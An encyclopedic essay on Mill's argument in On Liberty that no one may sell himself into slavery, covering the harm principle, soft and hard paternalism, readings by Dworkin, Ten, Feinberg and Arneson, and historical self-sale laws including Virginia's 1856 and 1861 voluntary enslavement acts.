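# Mill's argument that liberty does not include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery

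## Mill's passage and the principle it seems to break

John Stuart Mill (1806–1873) was an English philosopher and political economist. His essay *On Liberty* (1859) is one of the standard defences of individual freedom. Its central rule is that society may not compel a competent adult to act, or to refrain from acting, merely for that adult's own good. Yet in the last chapter Mill approves of laws under which no one can sell himself into slavery, even if he wants to. Philosophers still disagree about what reason he gives in his nine sentences on the case. That reason determines whether his argument also applies to a marriage that neither partner can leave, a people that gives up governing itself, or a society that permanently hands its governing decisions to AI systems.

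Mill dedicated the book to his wife, Harriet Taylor Mill, who had died the year before, and called her "in part the author" of the best in his writings. Some scholars now accept that she was a co-author, partly because of a statistical study of the essay's style, and a 2026 edition names both as authors. David Brink (2026), in *Notes to Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, thinks the case is serious but not yet decisive, since philosophical friends often shape each other's ideas without writing each other's books. Writers on the slavery passage have mostly referred only to Mill, and the argument does not depend on who wrote it.

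### The liberty principle

Early in *On Liberty*, Mill announces "one very simple principle", that society may use power over a competent adult against his will only to prevent harm to others. He adds that the person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." This is the liberty principle, which many writers call the harm principle. Gerald Dworkin pointed out in *Paternalism* (1971) that it contains two claims. The first is that preventing harm to others is sometimes a good enough reason for compulsion, and the second is that the person's own good never is. The slavery passage seems to conflict with the second claim.

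Mill uses "power" to mean compulsion, whether through legal penalties or what he calls the moral coercion of public opinion. Neighbours may reason with a man, plead with him or warn him, but they may not punish him for going his own way. The principle covers only people in the maturity of their faculties. It excludes children and what Mill called backward states of society, where he thought despotism legitimate so long as it aimed at improvement and achieved it. The exclusion of those societies now seems objectionable, but it shows that he thought the claim to liberty depended on the capacity to learn from free discussion and did not come simply with being born human.

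Mill protects self-regarding conduct, which directly concerns only the agent's interests, or those of others "only with their free, voluntary, and undeceived consent and participation". The inclusion of consensual conduct reflects an old legal maxim, *volenti non fit injuria* (a willing person suffers no wrong). As Brink remarks in the main encyclopedia entry, *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, a boxer whose opponent breaks his nose has been harmed, but he cannot fairly complain because he accepted the risk.

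Mill defends all of this by appeal to utility, not natural right. He says that he will forgo whatever help his argument might get from "the idea of abstract right, as a thing independent of utility". As a utilitarian, he judged acts and institutions by what they contribute to happiness, though he meant utility "in the largest sense", grounded on the permanent interests of human beings who can develop. He therefore cannot follow John Locke, who argued against voluntary slavery from natural law, and say that liberty by its nature cannot be given away. Nor can he say that a man owns himself and may therefore dispose of himself whatever the consequences. He does write that over his own body and mind "the individual is sovereign", but he must justify that sovereignty by showing that it serves people's interests.

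It is odd, then, that a utilitarian should ban paternalism absolutely. Dworkin reconstructs the reasoning as follows. Restraint is an evil, so anyone who proposes it must justify it. Where conduct is self-regarding, he cannot appeal to the protection of others. He can appeal only to the agent's own good, which is never enough to justify compulsion, because compulsion either fails to advance that good or does more damage than it repairs. The argument depends on this claim about the effects of compulsion, which Mill supports with the generalisations that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and that when the public interferes in purely personal conduct, it will probably interfere wrongly and in the wrong place.

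Generalisations of this kind support a strong presumption against interference, but not an absolute ban. Dworkin's own example of a case where interference might be the lesser evil is preventing a man from selling himself into slavery. He concludes that Mill's essay also contains a second argument, that the power to choose is a good however unwise the choice, and that coercing someone for his own good denies his standing as an independent agent. In *Mill on Liberty* (1980), C. L. Ten also finds elements in Mill's defence of liberty that a consistent utilitarian could not accept. Both arguments reappear in the slavery passage, and part of the later disagreement is about which of them supports Mill's conclusion there.

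### Soft and hard paternalism

Mill does allow one kind of interference for a person's own benefit. If an official sees a man about to cross a bridge that the official knows is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, Mill says the official may seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty", because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river. In a variant from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism, there is time to shout, but the man speaks only Japanese.

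Interference of this sort is soft paternalism, which protects a person from a choice that is not sufficiently informed or voluntary. Hard paternalism overrides an informed and voluntary choice for the chooser's own good. Ten calls these weak and strong paternalism, and he offers a test for telling them apart. One can find fault with the decision (the agent was ignorant, in a frenzy, or under someone's control) or with its consequences (it will hurt him). A soft paternalist intervenes only when both faults are present, while a hard paternalist needs only the second. Joel Feinberg, whose work shaped much of the later debate, favored the soft position. As Richard Arneson summarizes him in *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980), the state may prevent self-regarding harm only when the conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or may intervene temporarily to find out whether it is.

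The bridge example also shows the limits Mill places on intervention. If the danger is uncertain, he says, only the traveller can judge whether his motive for crossing is good enough, and the official should warn him and let him cross. Mill makes exceptions for children, the delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed to reflect. For everyone else, the liberty principle allows soft paternalism and was written to exclude hard paternalism. The first question about the slavery exception, Mill's approval of laws that refuse to recognise a self-sale, is therefore whether it is soft or hard paternalism.

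### The passage in six steps

Mill presents the fifth chapter of *On Liberty* as "specimens of application", meant to clarify the meaning and limits of his doctrine. The slavery case comes up while he is discussing what several people may settle among themselves by agreement. People change their minds, so they often need to bind themselves to one another, and as a general rule they should keep such engagements. But the laws of probably every country, he says, make exceptions. Courts do not hold people to engagements that violate the rights of third parties, and they sometimes release a person from an engagement just because it would harm him. Mill's example of the second exception is an engagement by which a person sells himself, or allows himself to be sold, as a slave. He says that in England and most other civilised countries this would be "null and void; neither enforced by law nor by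 opinion".

He calls the ground for this rule "apparent" and then gives it, in an order that can be set out as six steps.

1. Society leaves a person's voluntary acts alone, except for the sake of others, out of "consideration for his liberty".
2. His voluntary choice is evidence that what he chooses is "desirable, or at the least endurable, to him", and on the whole he secures his own good best by his own means.
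3. By selling himself as a slave he abdicates his liberty and gives up all future use of it after that one act.
4. He therefore defeats, in his own case, the very purpose that justified leaving him free to dispose of himself.
5. From then on his position lacks the presumption in its favour that "his voluntarily remaining in it" would supply.
6. A principle that protects freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free".

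The argument's last sentence restates the sixth step by saying that it is not freedom to be allowed to alienate one's freedom. Mill then says that these reasons are "evidently of far wider application", but that the necessities of life limit them everywhere, since we must continually consent to some limits on our freedom, though never to give it up. He then discusses the Prussian writer Wilhelm von Humboldt's views on marriage and contracts of service.

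The steps are less closely connected than their numbering makes them look. Only the fourth has a "therefore". The first two give different reasons for leaving people alone, one that mentions liberty and one that treats choice as a sign of what is good for the chooser, and Mill does not say how they fit together. In the fifth, he turns from the day of the sale to the years that follow, without explaining whether this adds a new reason or develops the fourth.

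"Liberty" in the first step can also be read in more than one way. In his 1980 article, Arneson distinguishes freedom, the opportunity to act on one's desires, from autonomy, the right to make one's own voluntary self-regarding choices and to answer for the results. A law that blocks a self-sale may leave the seller with more freedom over his lifetime, but it reduces his autonomy by preventing him from making a decision about his own life. The remaining steps follow fairly easily if Mill means freedom in the first step, but if he means autonomy, the fourth step needs much more argument than he gives.

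### Why it looks like a breach

If the seller is a sane adult, the buyer has not deceived him, and no dependants or creditors stand to lose, the bargain is self-regarding by Mill's definition, since the only other person it directly concerns has agreed to it. Mill describes the seller as "voluntarily disposing of his own lot in life", so he does not seem to have in mind someone like the man who steps onto an unsafe bridge without knowing the danger. He also introduces the sale as an example of an engagement that injures the person who makes it. Since Mill says elsewhere that a person's own good is not a sufficient warrant for compelling him, he appears to endorse the hard paternalism that the same book condemns.

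Dworkin calls the slavery case the one exception to Mill's prohibition of paternalism. Frank Lovett, in a chapter of Ten's edited collection *Mill's On Liberty* (2008), describes it as an exception to an exception: society may restrict conduct that harms others, except where the person harmed consents, unless what he consents to is slavery. Brink accepts that Mill breaks his own rule but thinks he does so for a principled reason. On Brink's account, liberty is important because it lets a person exercise the capacity to deliberate and decide, and the value of exercising that capacity counts against a liberty to destroy its future use. Brink concludes that the "one very simple principle" is over-simple, because if the exception stands, preventing harm to others is not the only acceptable reason for restricting liberty.

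Ten points out that Mill lets people give up freedom in other cases, so the seller's loss of freedom cannot by itself be what is wrong with a slave contract. People give up some freedom in ordinary contracts, and they often accept a net loss of it in return for income or comfort. Mill even argued against suppressing polygamy among the Mormons. He thought the institution directly violated the principle of liberty by holding women in subjection, but he still held that outsiders should leave it alone because the women had entered it as voluntarily as women entered any other marriage. Mill therefore needs a special reason to reject slave contracts, and Ten suggests it is that the slave gives up his freedom completely and permanently.

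### Void contracts and punished acts

Mill approves of treating a contract to sell oneself into slavery as void, which means that courts will not enforce it, but not that the state punishes anyone for signing it. If a man signs, goes to the buyer's house and obeys every order until he dies, no official need stop him, and Ten is explicit that on his interpretation of Mill a person may become another's lifelong slave in this sense. But the man cannot give the buyer a claim that would hold if he changed his mind. If he leaves in the fourth year, the state will not bring him back. And since opinion does not enforce the bargain either, his neighbours should not treat him as a man who broke his word.

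Dworkin thinks that refusing to enforce a contract interferes with liberty. He lists paternalistic laws that penalize conduct, such as laws against duelling or riding a motorcycle without a helmet, and separately lists rules that make it difficult or impossible for people to carry out their plans. The rule against contracts for perpetual servitude comes first on the second list. But Mill states the liberty principle as a limit on compulsion, by penalty or by social pressure, and a court that declines to enforce a contract compels nobody. Someone who reads the principle literally could therefore say that refusing to enforce a slavery contract does not break it.

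That answer is partly right, but it overlooks that the would-be seller loses an option. Few buyers will pay much for a promise they cannot enforce, so a man who wants the price of his freedom more than the freedom itself will not get that price. Mill himself describes the rule as "limiting" the seller's power over his own lot, and he evidently thought that such a limit needed a justification in terms of liberty.

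The court's refusal to enforce the sale falls first on the buyer, who sues and gets nothing. Dworkin uses the term "impure paternalism" for measures that restrict one person to benefit another who could have avoided the harm by choosing differently. He thinks it is a mistake to present them as ordinary protection against harm, because the harm requires the victim's cooperation. His point is strong on the day of the sale but weaker in the fourth year, when the slave has stopped cooperating and the buyer wants the state's help to make him continue.

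### The earlier version

Mill had used the same example about a decade earlier, on quite different grounds. In *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Book V, Chapter 1, he argues against people who would confine government to protecting its citizens from force and fraud. He replies that governments everywhere do more than that. They enforce contracts, for instance, and they decide which contracts are fit to be enforced, even among those made without cheating or compulsion. He writes that it is "not for the public good" that people should have the power to bind themselves by certain promises, and that courts refuse to uphold some agreements, either to protect "the interest of the promiser" or on wider grounds of public policy. He says the courts of England and most other European countries would declare void a contract by which a person sells himself as a slave.

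Slavery is the first and plainest example in this argument, but it has no special standing. Mill goes on to contracts for prostitution and to marriages on terms other than those the law lays down. He argues that once anyone accepts expediency as a reason for refusing to enforce one engagement, the same question arises about all of them: a contract to labour for very low wages or very long hours, a contract to stay in one person's service for more than a very limited period, a marriage for life that one of the partners now deliberately wants to end. The legislator has to decide each of these, and Mill gives him no rule beyond the general advantage.

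The two grounds are very different. In the *Principles*, the promiser's own interest counts openly as a reason, and a legislator weighs it with everything else. In *On Liberty*, Mill has ruled out that reason for compulsion, so he needs an argument that starts from the seller's liberty and concludes that he may not make the sale. Both books rest on utility, but in the later one Mill has to apply it through the value of liberty and cannot simply add it up case by case. The earlier ground therefore easily explains why the law might void a self-sale, but not how someone who holds the liberty principle can agree.

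In both books Mill asks what courts should enforce, and he moves almost directly from the slave to the long-term servant and the unhappy spouse. This is some evidence, though hardly proof, that he was thinking less about the wickedness or folly of the sale than about the use of public force to hold someone to it later.

### Four readings

Four explanations of the passage deserve serious consideration, and each relies on different steps. The soft-paternalist reading is that the law voids a self-sale because it is doubtful that anyone's agreement to become a slave is truly informed and voluntary, so the evidence described in step 2 is missing. The freedom-maximizing reading, based on steps 1, 3 and 4, is that voiding the sale preserves more freedom over the seller's whole life than the sale would leave him. The self-defeat reading, based on step 6 and a stricter interpretation of step 4, is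 that a right to choose cannot coherently include a right to end one's own power of choice. The enforcement reading, based on step 5 and the fact that the contract is merely void, is that the exception keeps the law from being used to harm a slave who no longer consents.

The soft-paternalist reading has the least support in Mill's wording, since none of the six steps mentions ignorance or pressure. Its appeal is that it would leave the liberty principle intact. If the seller never made a proper choice, the slavery exception is the same kind of case as the unsafe bridge, and the principle needs no amendment.

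## When the seller may not know what he is agreeing to

Mill's official may seize the traveller who does not know that the bridge is unsafe, but may only warn one who has heard that it is risky and still wants to cross. A man about to sell himself could be in either position. If he cannot read the deed, or believes it binds him for seven years when it binds him for life, he does not desire to become a slave, any more than the traveller desires to fall, and someone who stops him does not thwart his wishes. If he understands the terms and is unsure only whether his master will be cruel, Mill's rule seems to be that others may tell him what they know about masters but must leave the decision to him.

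Mill also had a milder remedy for ignorance than refusing to enforce a contract. Earlier in the same chapter of *On Liberty*, he says the state may require a warning label on poisons, because the buyer cannot wish not to know that the substance is poisonous. He opposes requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because this would always add to the cost and would sometimes prevent people with a legitimate use for the drug from getting it. He prefers what Jeremy Bentham called "preappointed evidence", a record that the parties make at the time in case of a later dispute. He notes that the law already requires signatures and witnesses before it will enforce a contract, partly to show that nothing in the circumstances made it invalid.

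If Mill's worry about self-sale had been ignorance or pressure, he could have asked for warnings and witnesses, as he does for the sale of poisons. Instead he approves of laws under which no formality can make the contract binding. This is stronger evidence against the soft-paternalist reading than his failure to mention ignorance. A defender of that reading has to say that signatures and witnesses are enough for a lease or a purchase of poison but not for selling oneself for life, and Joel Feinberg's work gives reasons for saying so.

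### How voluntary a choice has to be

Feinberg first set out his standard in "Legal Paternalism" (1971), reprinted in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*. A person takes a risk fully voluntarily when he knows all the relevant facts and is under no pressure or compulsion. Misinformation, neurosis, excitement, drink and immature reasoning all make a choice less voluntary. At the bottom of the scale is someone who sprinkles arsenic on his eggs, believing it is salt. Feinberg argues that such choices are as alien to the person who makes them as someone else's choices would be, so protecting him from them is much like protecting him from other people. In 1980 Arneson called this standard a "very severe hedging" of the absolute ban that Mill meant to assert.

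By the time of *Harm to Self* (1986), the third volume of his work on the limits of the criminal law, Feinberg had concluded that hardly anyone makes a perfectly voluntary choice. He lists the conditions for one and shows that almost every condition has exceptions. If a false belief about the outcome were enough to make a choice involuntary, nobody who lost a bet could have made it voluntarily. A headache may cloud a man's judgement about a contract without casting doubt on his decision to take an aspirin. So Feinberg asks whether a choice is voluntary enough for the purpose at hand, and he lets the required level vary.

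The level rises with the size and probability of the harm. If A sees B spreading cherry jam on his toast in the belief that it is strawberry, A has no right to use force. If B is pouring arsenic on his eggs, A must stop him and find out whether he knows what he is doing. The level also rises when the harm is irreversible, because a mistake about whether the person really consented cannot then be corrected. A man wrongly held to a year's hard labour loses a year, but if a court wrongly holds him to slavery for life, it may never have reason to reconsider whether he consented.

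This can look like an indirect form of hard paternalism, since the people with the most to lose face the strictest test. Feinberg answers that soft paternalists want to prevent harms that people have not truly chosen, and that they have more reason to make sure a harm was chosen when it is great. He would not raise the standard merely because the person's goal seems not to be worth the risk, since that would replace the chooser's values with the observer's. He repeatedly points out that an unreasonable choice can be entirely voluntary.

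A high standard of voluntariness requires more than correct answers about the terms. Someone who means to take heroin may know the dangers only as facts, and Feinberg suggests it might help him to talk to advanced addicts in their squalid rooms. If he still wants the drug after taking the dangers to heart, his choice is voluntary even by this standard. A would-be slave could likewise spend time with people in bondage, or serve his buyer for a trial year.

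It is harder to decide whether a desperate person's consent is voluntary. Feinberg describes a prisoner, nine years into a fifty-year sentence, who can leave after ten if he spends twelve months as a subject in a dangerous medical experiment. He has little choice by the standards of ordinary life, but by the standards of prison one could call his consent voluntary so long as nobody has drugged, threatened or misled him. A starving man who sells himself for food raises the same difficulty. Arneson had suggested that slave contracts resemble usurious loans, in which the stronger party's bargaining position has a coercive effect on the weaker. Feinberg accepts this for people who would give anything for a loaf of bread, and mentions those who submitted to powerful lords in the chaos after Rome fell. But he doubts that it explains the law of a settled modern country, because the most convincing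 rational sellers he can imagine are idealists, not paupers.

### Why a state might void every sale

Feinberg normally treats the suspicion that a choice is involuntary as grounds for stopping someone only until the case can be examined. A policeman who sees a man about to chop off his own hand with an axe may use force to stop him, because there is a strong presumption that nobody would do such a thing voluntarily. But a tribunal must then look into the case, and if it finds the man calm, competent and free from pressure, it has to let him go ahead. In 1971 Feinberg put the burden of proof on the man, though he wondered whether that was too much to expect. By 1986 he thought this demand "a dubious compliment" to the man's autonomy and preferred that the tribunal collect the evidence itself.

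A self-sale gives up all of a person's rights for good, so Feinberg would apply a higher standard of voluntariness to it than to any other agreement, except perhaps a suicide pact or a request for euthanasia. He thinks a seller could meet this standard, but it would be hard to find out whether he had. Thorough testing would be slow and expensive, though Feinberg attaches little weight to the expense, since there would be few cases and the buyers could pay. He is more worried that even expensive tests would sometimes be wrong, and that some mentally ill people, for example, would end up as slaves. He suggests that it is better to wrongly refuse a hundred people than to wrongly permit one, so the state might be justified in presuming, with no chance of rebuttal, that every self-sale is nonvoluntary.

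Feinberg's ratio is only an illustration, but it shows how accurate the argument requires courts to be. Suppose that courts approve 1,000 sales and that ten of the sellers had not truly consented. A ban would wrongly refuse 990 people to save ten, or 99 for each person saved, and on Feinberg's ratio it would be worth having. With nine mistakes the figure is about 110, and the ratio no longer settles the question. The ratio therefore supports a ban unless the courts are right about more than 99 in every 100 sellers they approve. No test of a person's state of mind is likely to be that accurate, so if the weighting is fair, the argument for a blanket rule is strong.

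Feinberg thinks Mill's paragraph is most naturally read as an appeal to the seller's own good, and especially to his freedom. He offers the presumption against consent as one of several grounds on which a liberal could support the same law, but he does not say that Mill had it in mind. Those who read Mill as a soft paternalist take this argument from Feinberg and attribute it to Mill.

### The seller who passes every check

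Feinberg also supplies the best test case, a benevolent man who agrees to become a slave for ten million dollars, which he wants for a sick widow's children or for medical research. The buyer pays a third party in advance, because a slave would have no right to collect. The man is not a masochist, feels no crushing guilt and has no particular wish to sacrifice himself. Feinberg asks whether the bargain is any stranger than risking one's life to race motorcycles or climb mountains. Suppose also that the man has thought about it for ten years, has served the buyer for one of them, and has satisfied every doctor and judge the state could find to examine him. Refusing to recognise the sale would then require a reason that applies to him.

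Szerletics, in *John Stuart Mill, soft paternalism and mental capacity*, cites Raphael Cohen-Almagor's suggestion that a person who chose slavery would be too irrational to be left in full charge of his own future. This infers the defect from the decision, whatever doctors say about the person. Feinberg objects to such reasoning as circular. He holds that an odd choice may justify an inquiry, but that there must be other evidence of illness or confusion to conclude that the choice was nonvoluntary. *A liberal argument for slavery* (2003) also denies that consent to a slavery contract is necessarily involuntary or irrational, and argues that the law ought to permit such contracts.

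Mill could hardly have held that wanting an unusual contract is enough to prove incapacity. In *On Liberty*, he complained that people who did "what nobody does" risked a commission *de lunatico*, an inquiry into their sanity that could strip them of their property. Szerletics points to the footnote in which Mill describes with outrage how such inquiries pried into the smallest details of a person's life and put anything unusual before the jury as evidence of madness.

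If the man's consent is sound and the law voids his contract because slavery would be bad for him, that is hard paternalism. The remaining possibility is that the law refuses him in order to protect other sellers, who are confused or frightened and whom the courts would fail to detect if they enforced any such contracts. This is not paternalism towards the benevolent man, since his own good is no part of the reason. But Feinberg accepts that his presumption might restrain some rational bargainers unfairly. The benevolent man has done nothing to the people whom the rule protects, and neither he nor the children get the money, because nobody will pay ten million dollars for a servant who may leave the following week.

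Mill was suspicious of rules like this, which restrict everyone because of some people. In *On Liberty* he opposes limiting the number of beer-houses to reduce temptation, because it would inconvenience everyone on account of those who would abuse the opportunity. He thought the policy fit only for a society that treats its working people as children or savages. A legislator could reply that a drinker usually has another chance and a slave does not, and that the law withholds one legal power without forbidding any way of life. That reply seems reasonable, and it makes Feinberg's blanket rule defensible as public policy. The rule is weaker as an interpretation of Mill. It depends on how often courts make mistakes, so it would lapse if someone invented a reliable test of consent. Mill says that the ground for the law is "apparent" and that this extreme case shows it very clearly. He does not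 mention courts' mistakes, and his remark that a person cannot be free not to be free does not depend on how accurate courts are.

### Mill's own use of "voluntary"

Another objection is that Mill himself calls the sale voluntary. The soft paternalist's best reply comes from the second and fifth steps of the passage, which concern what others can infer about a person's good from his choosing something and from his staying with it. A decision to become a slave supports only a weak inference, because the seller makes it once, usually before he has lived as a slave, and can never confirm it by choosing to stay. In the *Principles* Mill doubts that people can judge irrevocably now what will be best for them at some distant time. Feinberg remarks on the slavery passage's cautious language. He notes that evidence falls short of proof, and that Mill leaves room for exceptions when he says that leaving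 people alone serves their good "on the whole".

The reply explains why Mill might put less trust in this choice than in others, but it does not show that the choice is nonvoluntary. Mill starts from a voluntary choice and asks what it indicates about the chooser's good. If the law voids the sale because a voluntary choice is a poor guide to the seller's good, it is protecting him from his own misjudgement, which soft paternalism does not permit.

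A seller may not know what slavery is like until he is a slave, but a trial year would remove much of that ignorance. He would still be uncertain how the master will behave in twenty years and how he himself will feel about it, but Mill's rule for the risky bridge lets a person decide for himself whether to run an uncertain danger. Feinberg draws a similar line between mistakes of fact and mistakes about one's own values. He would stop a traveller who reads the warning sign, dismisses it as a capitalist plot and walks on, because the man still does not mean to fall. He would not stop one who assesses the danger correctly and accepts it for some purpose of his own, as the benevolent seller does.

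### Whether voluntariness matters as much as Feinberg thinks

Arneson once defended a near-complete ban on paternalism towards competent adults, though "not very consistently or successfully", as he later admitted. By 2005 he thought that hard paternalism is sometimes right. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, he argues that Feinberg faces two groups of opponents. One group thinks that a competent adult should be free to act on impulse or on a false belief if nobody is coercing him. Feinberg compares a person's authority over his own life to a nation's sovereignty. Arneson replies that the comparison favours this group, since nobody thinks the United States may send troops into Mexico because the Mexican government has based its policies on a demonstrably false theory.

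The hard paternalist, on the other side, cares how well people's lives go. Feinberg has already allowed interference with choices that are not voluntary enough, so he cannot answer the hard paternalist by praising self-rule without qualification. He has to hold that a great deal depends on whether a choice falls just above or just below the required level of voluntariness. Arneson says this makes "a fetish of voluntary choice". With luck, a person can have an excellent life without ever deliberating carefully, while someone who deliberates at every turn can still meet with disaster each time through bad luck.

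Arneson's most useful example for the slavery case is a law that makes people wear bright red in the woods during the hunting season. Feinberg could defend it as protection for walkers who have not thought about the danger, which restricts deliberate risk-takers only as a by-product. So Arneson supposes that everyone knows the risk, that those who ignore it must carry insurance, and that the hunters feel no distress if they shoot someone. He still thinks the law is obviously sensible, and concludes that harm to the reckless walkers themselves was always the main reason for it. We can test self-sale in the same way by supposing that the courts never make a mistake about consent. Anyone who still thinks the courts should refuse to enforce the contract must have some reason other than doubt about whether the seller agreed.

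Arneson's reason would be that hard paternalism is justified when the harm to a person is great and the interference with his self-rule is slight. He imagines Tom, a young man who wants to kill himself because someone else has adopted the rabbit he wanted. Tom is sane and knows that he would get over it. Feinberg's principles give Tom a right to kill himself, and Arneson thinks this shows a serious flaw in them. Arneson holds that people have a duty to make something worthwhile of their lives, for themselves or for others, and that the state may sometimes enforce that duty.

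This would justify voiding a frivolous sale, but it is less clear that it would justify voiding the benevolent one. Arneson distinguishes reckless conduct that helps nobody from a reasonable sacrifice for the benefit of others, and says that sensible paternalist policy aims to prevent only the first. A man who gives up his freedom to pay for medical research may well be making a reasonable sacrifice. So even a philosopher who rejects Mill's ban on paternalism may not have a paternalist reason to void every self-sale.

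Another of Arneson's arguments supports a blanket rule better. People differ, through no fault of their own, in how well they choose. Those who choose badly tend to have worse lives, and many of their worst decisions would count as voluntary. Arneson infers that a ban on paternalism favours people who are already better off. If so, a law that stops a few clear-headed people from selling themselves, but protects many who judge their own interests poorly, might be fair as well as prudent. But it would protect them from their own voluntary choices, which the liberty principle does not allow.

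### Sellers of doubtful capacity

Szerletics questions most writers' assumption that interfering with a nonvoluntary choice raises no serious moral problem, which he thinks has shaped their picture of Mill as a soft paternalist. He argues that voluntariness and mental capacity both come in degrees, so any threshold is partly arbitrary. Capacity also varies with the decision and the help available. A person with a mental disability may be unable to make one kind of choice but able to make another, especially if people he trusts explain it to him. Such support can be an alternative to deciding for him.

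Szerletics finds traces of these concerns in Mill. In a newspaper article of 1858, Mill protested that people in madhouses could not get a hearing because others took even their sober statements of fact for delusions. He thought a person needed only a "tolerable amount of common sense and experience", not full rationality, for their decisions to deserve respect. Szerletics admits that conclusions about Mill's view of mental disability must be speculative, and some of his evidence is weak. When Mill condemned the "capricious tyranny" that insane paupers suffered, he was attacking cruelty and indifference, not well-meant protection. His complaints about lunacy inquiries and disbelieved patients are better evidence, because in them he criticises how other people decide that someone's word does not count.

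Those complaints count against any scheme that examines would-be slaves one at a time. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a person has the capacity to make a decision if he can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate his decision. The benevolent seller can do all four. An examiner determined to refuse him would have to search his habits and opinions for signs of disorder, much as the juries in Mill's footnote did. A law that voids every self-sale spares him this, but only because it applies whether or not he understood and meant what he signed, so no court has to assess his mind.

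## People who have sold themselves into slavery

Real people have given up their freedom by agreement in many parts of the world, and in the 1850s several American states passed laws allowing this. Philosophers who discuss such agreements almost always use invented people, such as Feinberg's benevolent seller. The real cases bear directly on the soft-paternalist reading, which depends on the factual claim that hardly anyone who agrees to become a slave does so freely and with a clear understanding of what it means.

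Rio (2012) argues in *Self-sale and Voluntary Entry into Unfreedom, 300–1100* that the legal and literary sources of that period give an exceptionally misleading picture of self-sale. Historians have mostly attributed self-sale to force or need, but Rio also found people who entered unfreedom as a calculated move. Need certainly explains some cases. *Ties of unfreedom in late antiquity and early Islam* cites an account of people who tried to give themselves into permanent servitude but could not, evidently because food was too scarce for anyone to take them on.

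### Roman, Scottish and English law

Roman law treated self-sale as illegal, though Rio thinks it left some room for it in practice. The best-known exception concerned a free person over twenty who let someone sell him so that he could share the price. The usual explanation is that this was a fraud. After an accomplice sold him as a slave and they split the money, the man would prove that he had been free all along, leaving the buyer with nothing. The law therefore barred him from claiming his freedom. The economist David Ellerman counts this as a contractual route into slavery, but if the usual explanation is right, the rule punished cheats who had never meant to serve anyone, so it is poor evidence that Romans sincerely agreed to be slaves.

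Scotland and England provide clearer examples. *Quoniam Attachiamenta*, a fourteenth-century Scottish collection of laws, allowed a free man to give up his liberty in certain courts, and he could not recover it in his lifetime. In England, a person could lawfully consent to villeinage, the condition of an unfree peasant, well into the early modern period. Both examples come from *Voluntary slavery and the meaning of slavery* (2024), a study of how English writers have used the term. In the 1760s, the jurist William Blackstone still accepted contracts of perpetual service, which he compared to a very long apprenticeship, but he denied that the common law supported slavery that gave the master unlimited power over the slave's life.

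Many of these arrangements were more limited than the slavery Mill had in mind. In one district of south-western India around 1800, people bound themselves to lifelong service in return for their wedding expenses. Their masters could mortgage their services but never sell them. In early modern Russia, most people in the unfree class called *kholopy* had entered it by contract, either for a fixed period or until the master died.

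### How "slavery" came to mean something involuntary

"Voluntary slavery" now sounds like a contradiction, and *Voluntary slavery and the meaning of slavery* argues that abolitionists made it one. In late medieval Latin, *sclavus* came from the name of the Slavs, whom raiders seized and sold, so the word suggested violent capture. *Servus* referred to lawful bondage, which a person might enter by consent. By the end of the seventeenth century English translators were rendering *servus* as "slave", so one word covered both conditions. This helps explain why Hugo Grotius and Samuel Pufendorf, who took slavery to mean a master's right to lifelong service, accepted voluntary slavery, while Locke, who took it to mean arbitrary power over life and death, rejected it.

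The study's main example is Thomas Clarkson, a leader of the British campaign against the slave trade. His famous 1786 essay began as an entry for a Cambridge prize, for which candidates had to discuss whether it was lawful to enslave people against their will. Clarkson divided slavery into voluntary and involuntary, but he described people who had consented as more like servants and kept "slave" in its proper sense for those taken by force. This suited a campaign that needed slavery to be indefensible in every case. According to the study, it also led to people who agree to brutal conditions attracting less concern than kidnapping victims.

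This evidence about vocabulary shows that earlier writers saw no contradiction between consent and slavery. It does not show that the people who consented had any decent alternative, and the study accepts that many of them were trying to survive. For readers of Mill, it is mainly useful for ruling out the argument that self-sales are involuntary because of what the word "slavery" means, since the meaning changed for reasons that had little to do with how people came to agree to be enslaved. Whether self-sales were voluntary has to be determined from actual cases, and the best recorded are American.

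### Choosing a master in Virginia

In February 1856, three years before *On Liberty* appeared, Virginia became the first Southern state with a general law on what its legislators called voluntary enslavement. *An ACT providing for the voluntary enslavement of the free negroes* allowed a free Black woman of eighteen or man of twenty-one to ask a court for permission to become the slave of a named person. The petitioner signed in front of two witnesses, and the clerk posted a notice on the courthouse door for a month. The court then examined the petitioner and the proposed master separately, while the state's attorney watched for any injustice to the petitioner.

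If the court found no fraud or collusion, and no other good reason to refuse, it estimated what the petitioner would be worth as a slave. The master paid half that sum to the public treasury, and the petitioner received nothing. The master also gave a bond guaranteeing that the petitioner would never need support from public funds. Once the clerk had recorded all this, the petitioner had the same legal status as a person born into slavery.

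Five years later the legislators dropped the payment and tightened the inquiry. The Virginia General Assembly's *An ACT for the Voluntary Enslavement of Free Negroes* (1861) required a judge to question the applicant in person and satisfy himself that the applicant was acting freely and that "he fully understands the nature and object of the proceedings". The 1856 law had provided that a woman's existing children stayed free. The 1861 act gave the master custody of an applicant's free children and the use of their labour until the girls were eighteen and the boys twenty-one, when he owed them whatever the court had ordered.

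On paper, this closely resembles the tribunal Feinberg proposed for dangerous choices, and it includes the signatures and witnesses that Mill thought sufficient for the sale of poisons.

West (2020), in *Nominal slavery, free people of colour, and enslavement requests*, lists Alabama, Florida, Louisiana, Maryland, Tennessee and Texas among the states that followed and adopted similar provisions before the Civil War, while the legislatures of Georgia and South Carolina approved individual cases by special act. Arkansas went furthest by ordering every free Black person, in 1859, to leave the state by the beginning of 1860. The only lawful way to stay was to choose a master. Sheriffs could arrest anyone who did neither and hire them out to the highest bidder.

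Very few people used these laws. West found 143 petitions across the whole South, and the historian Ted Maris-Wolf found about 110 petitioners in Virginia alone. About a quarter of a million free Black people lived in the South in 1860, so well under one in a thousand asked to become a slave. Southern newspapers nevertheless used the petitions as propaganda to argue that Black people were better off in slavery.

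### Why they petitioned

Since 1806 Virginia had required newly freed people to leave the state within a year unless they got permission to stay. If they stayed without it, the state could sell them. Many had husbands, wives or children who were still slaves and could not go with them. Maris-Wolf (2011), in *Liberty, Bondage, and the Pursuit of Happiness*, argues that legal slavery could seem better than legal freedom to someone in this position if it meant keeping a family and a home.

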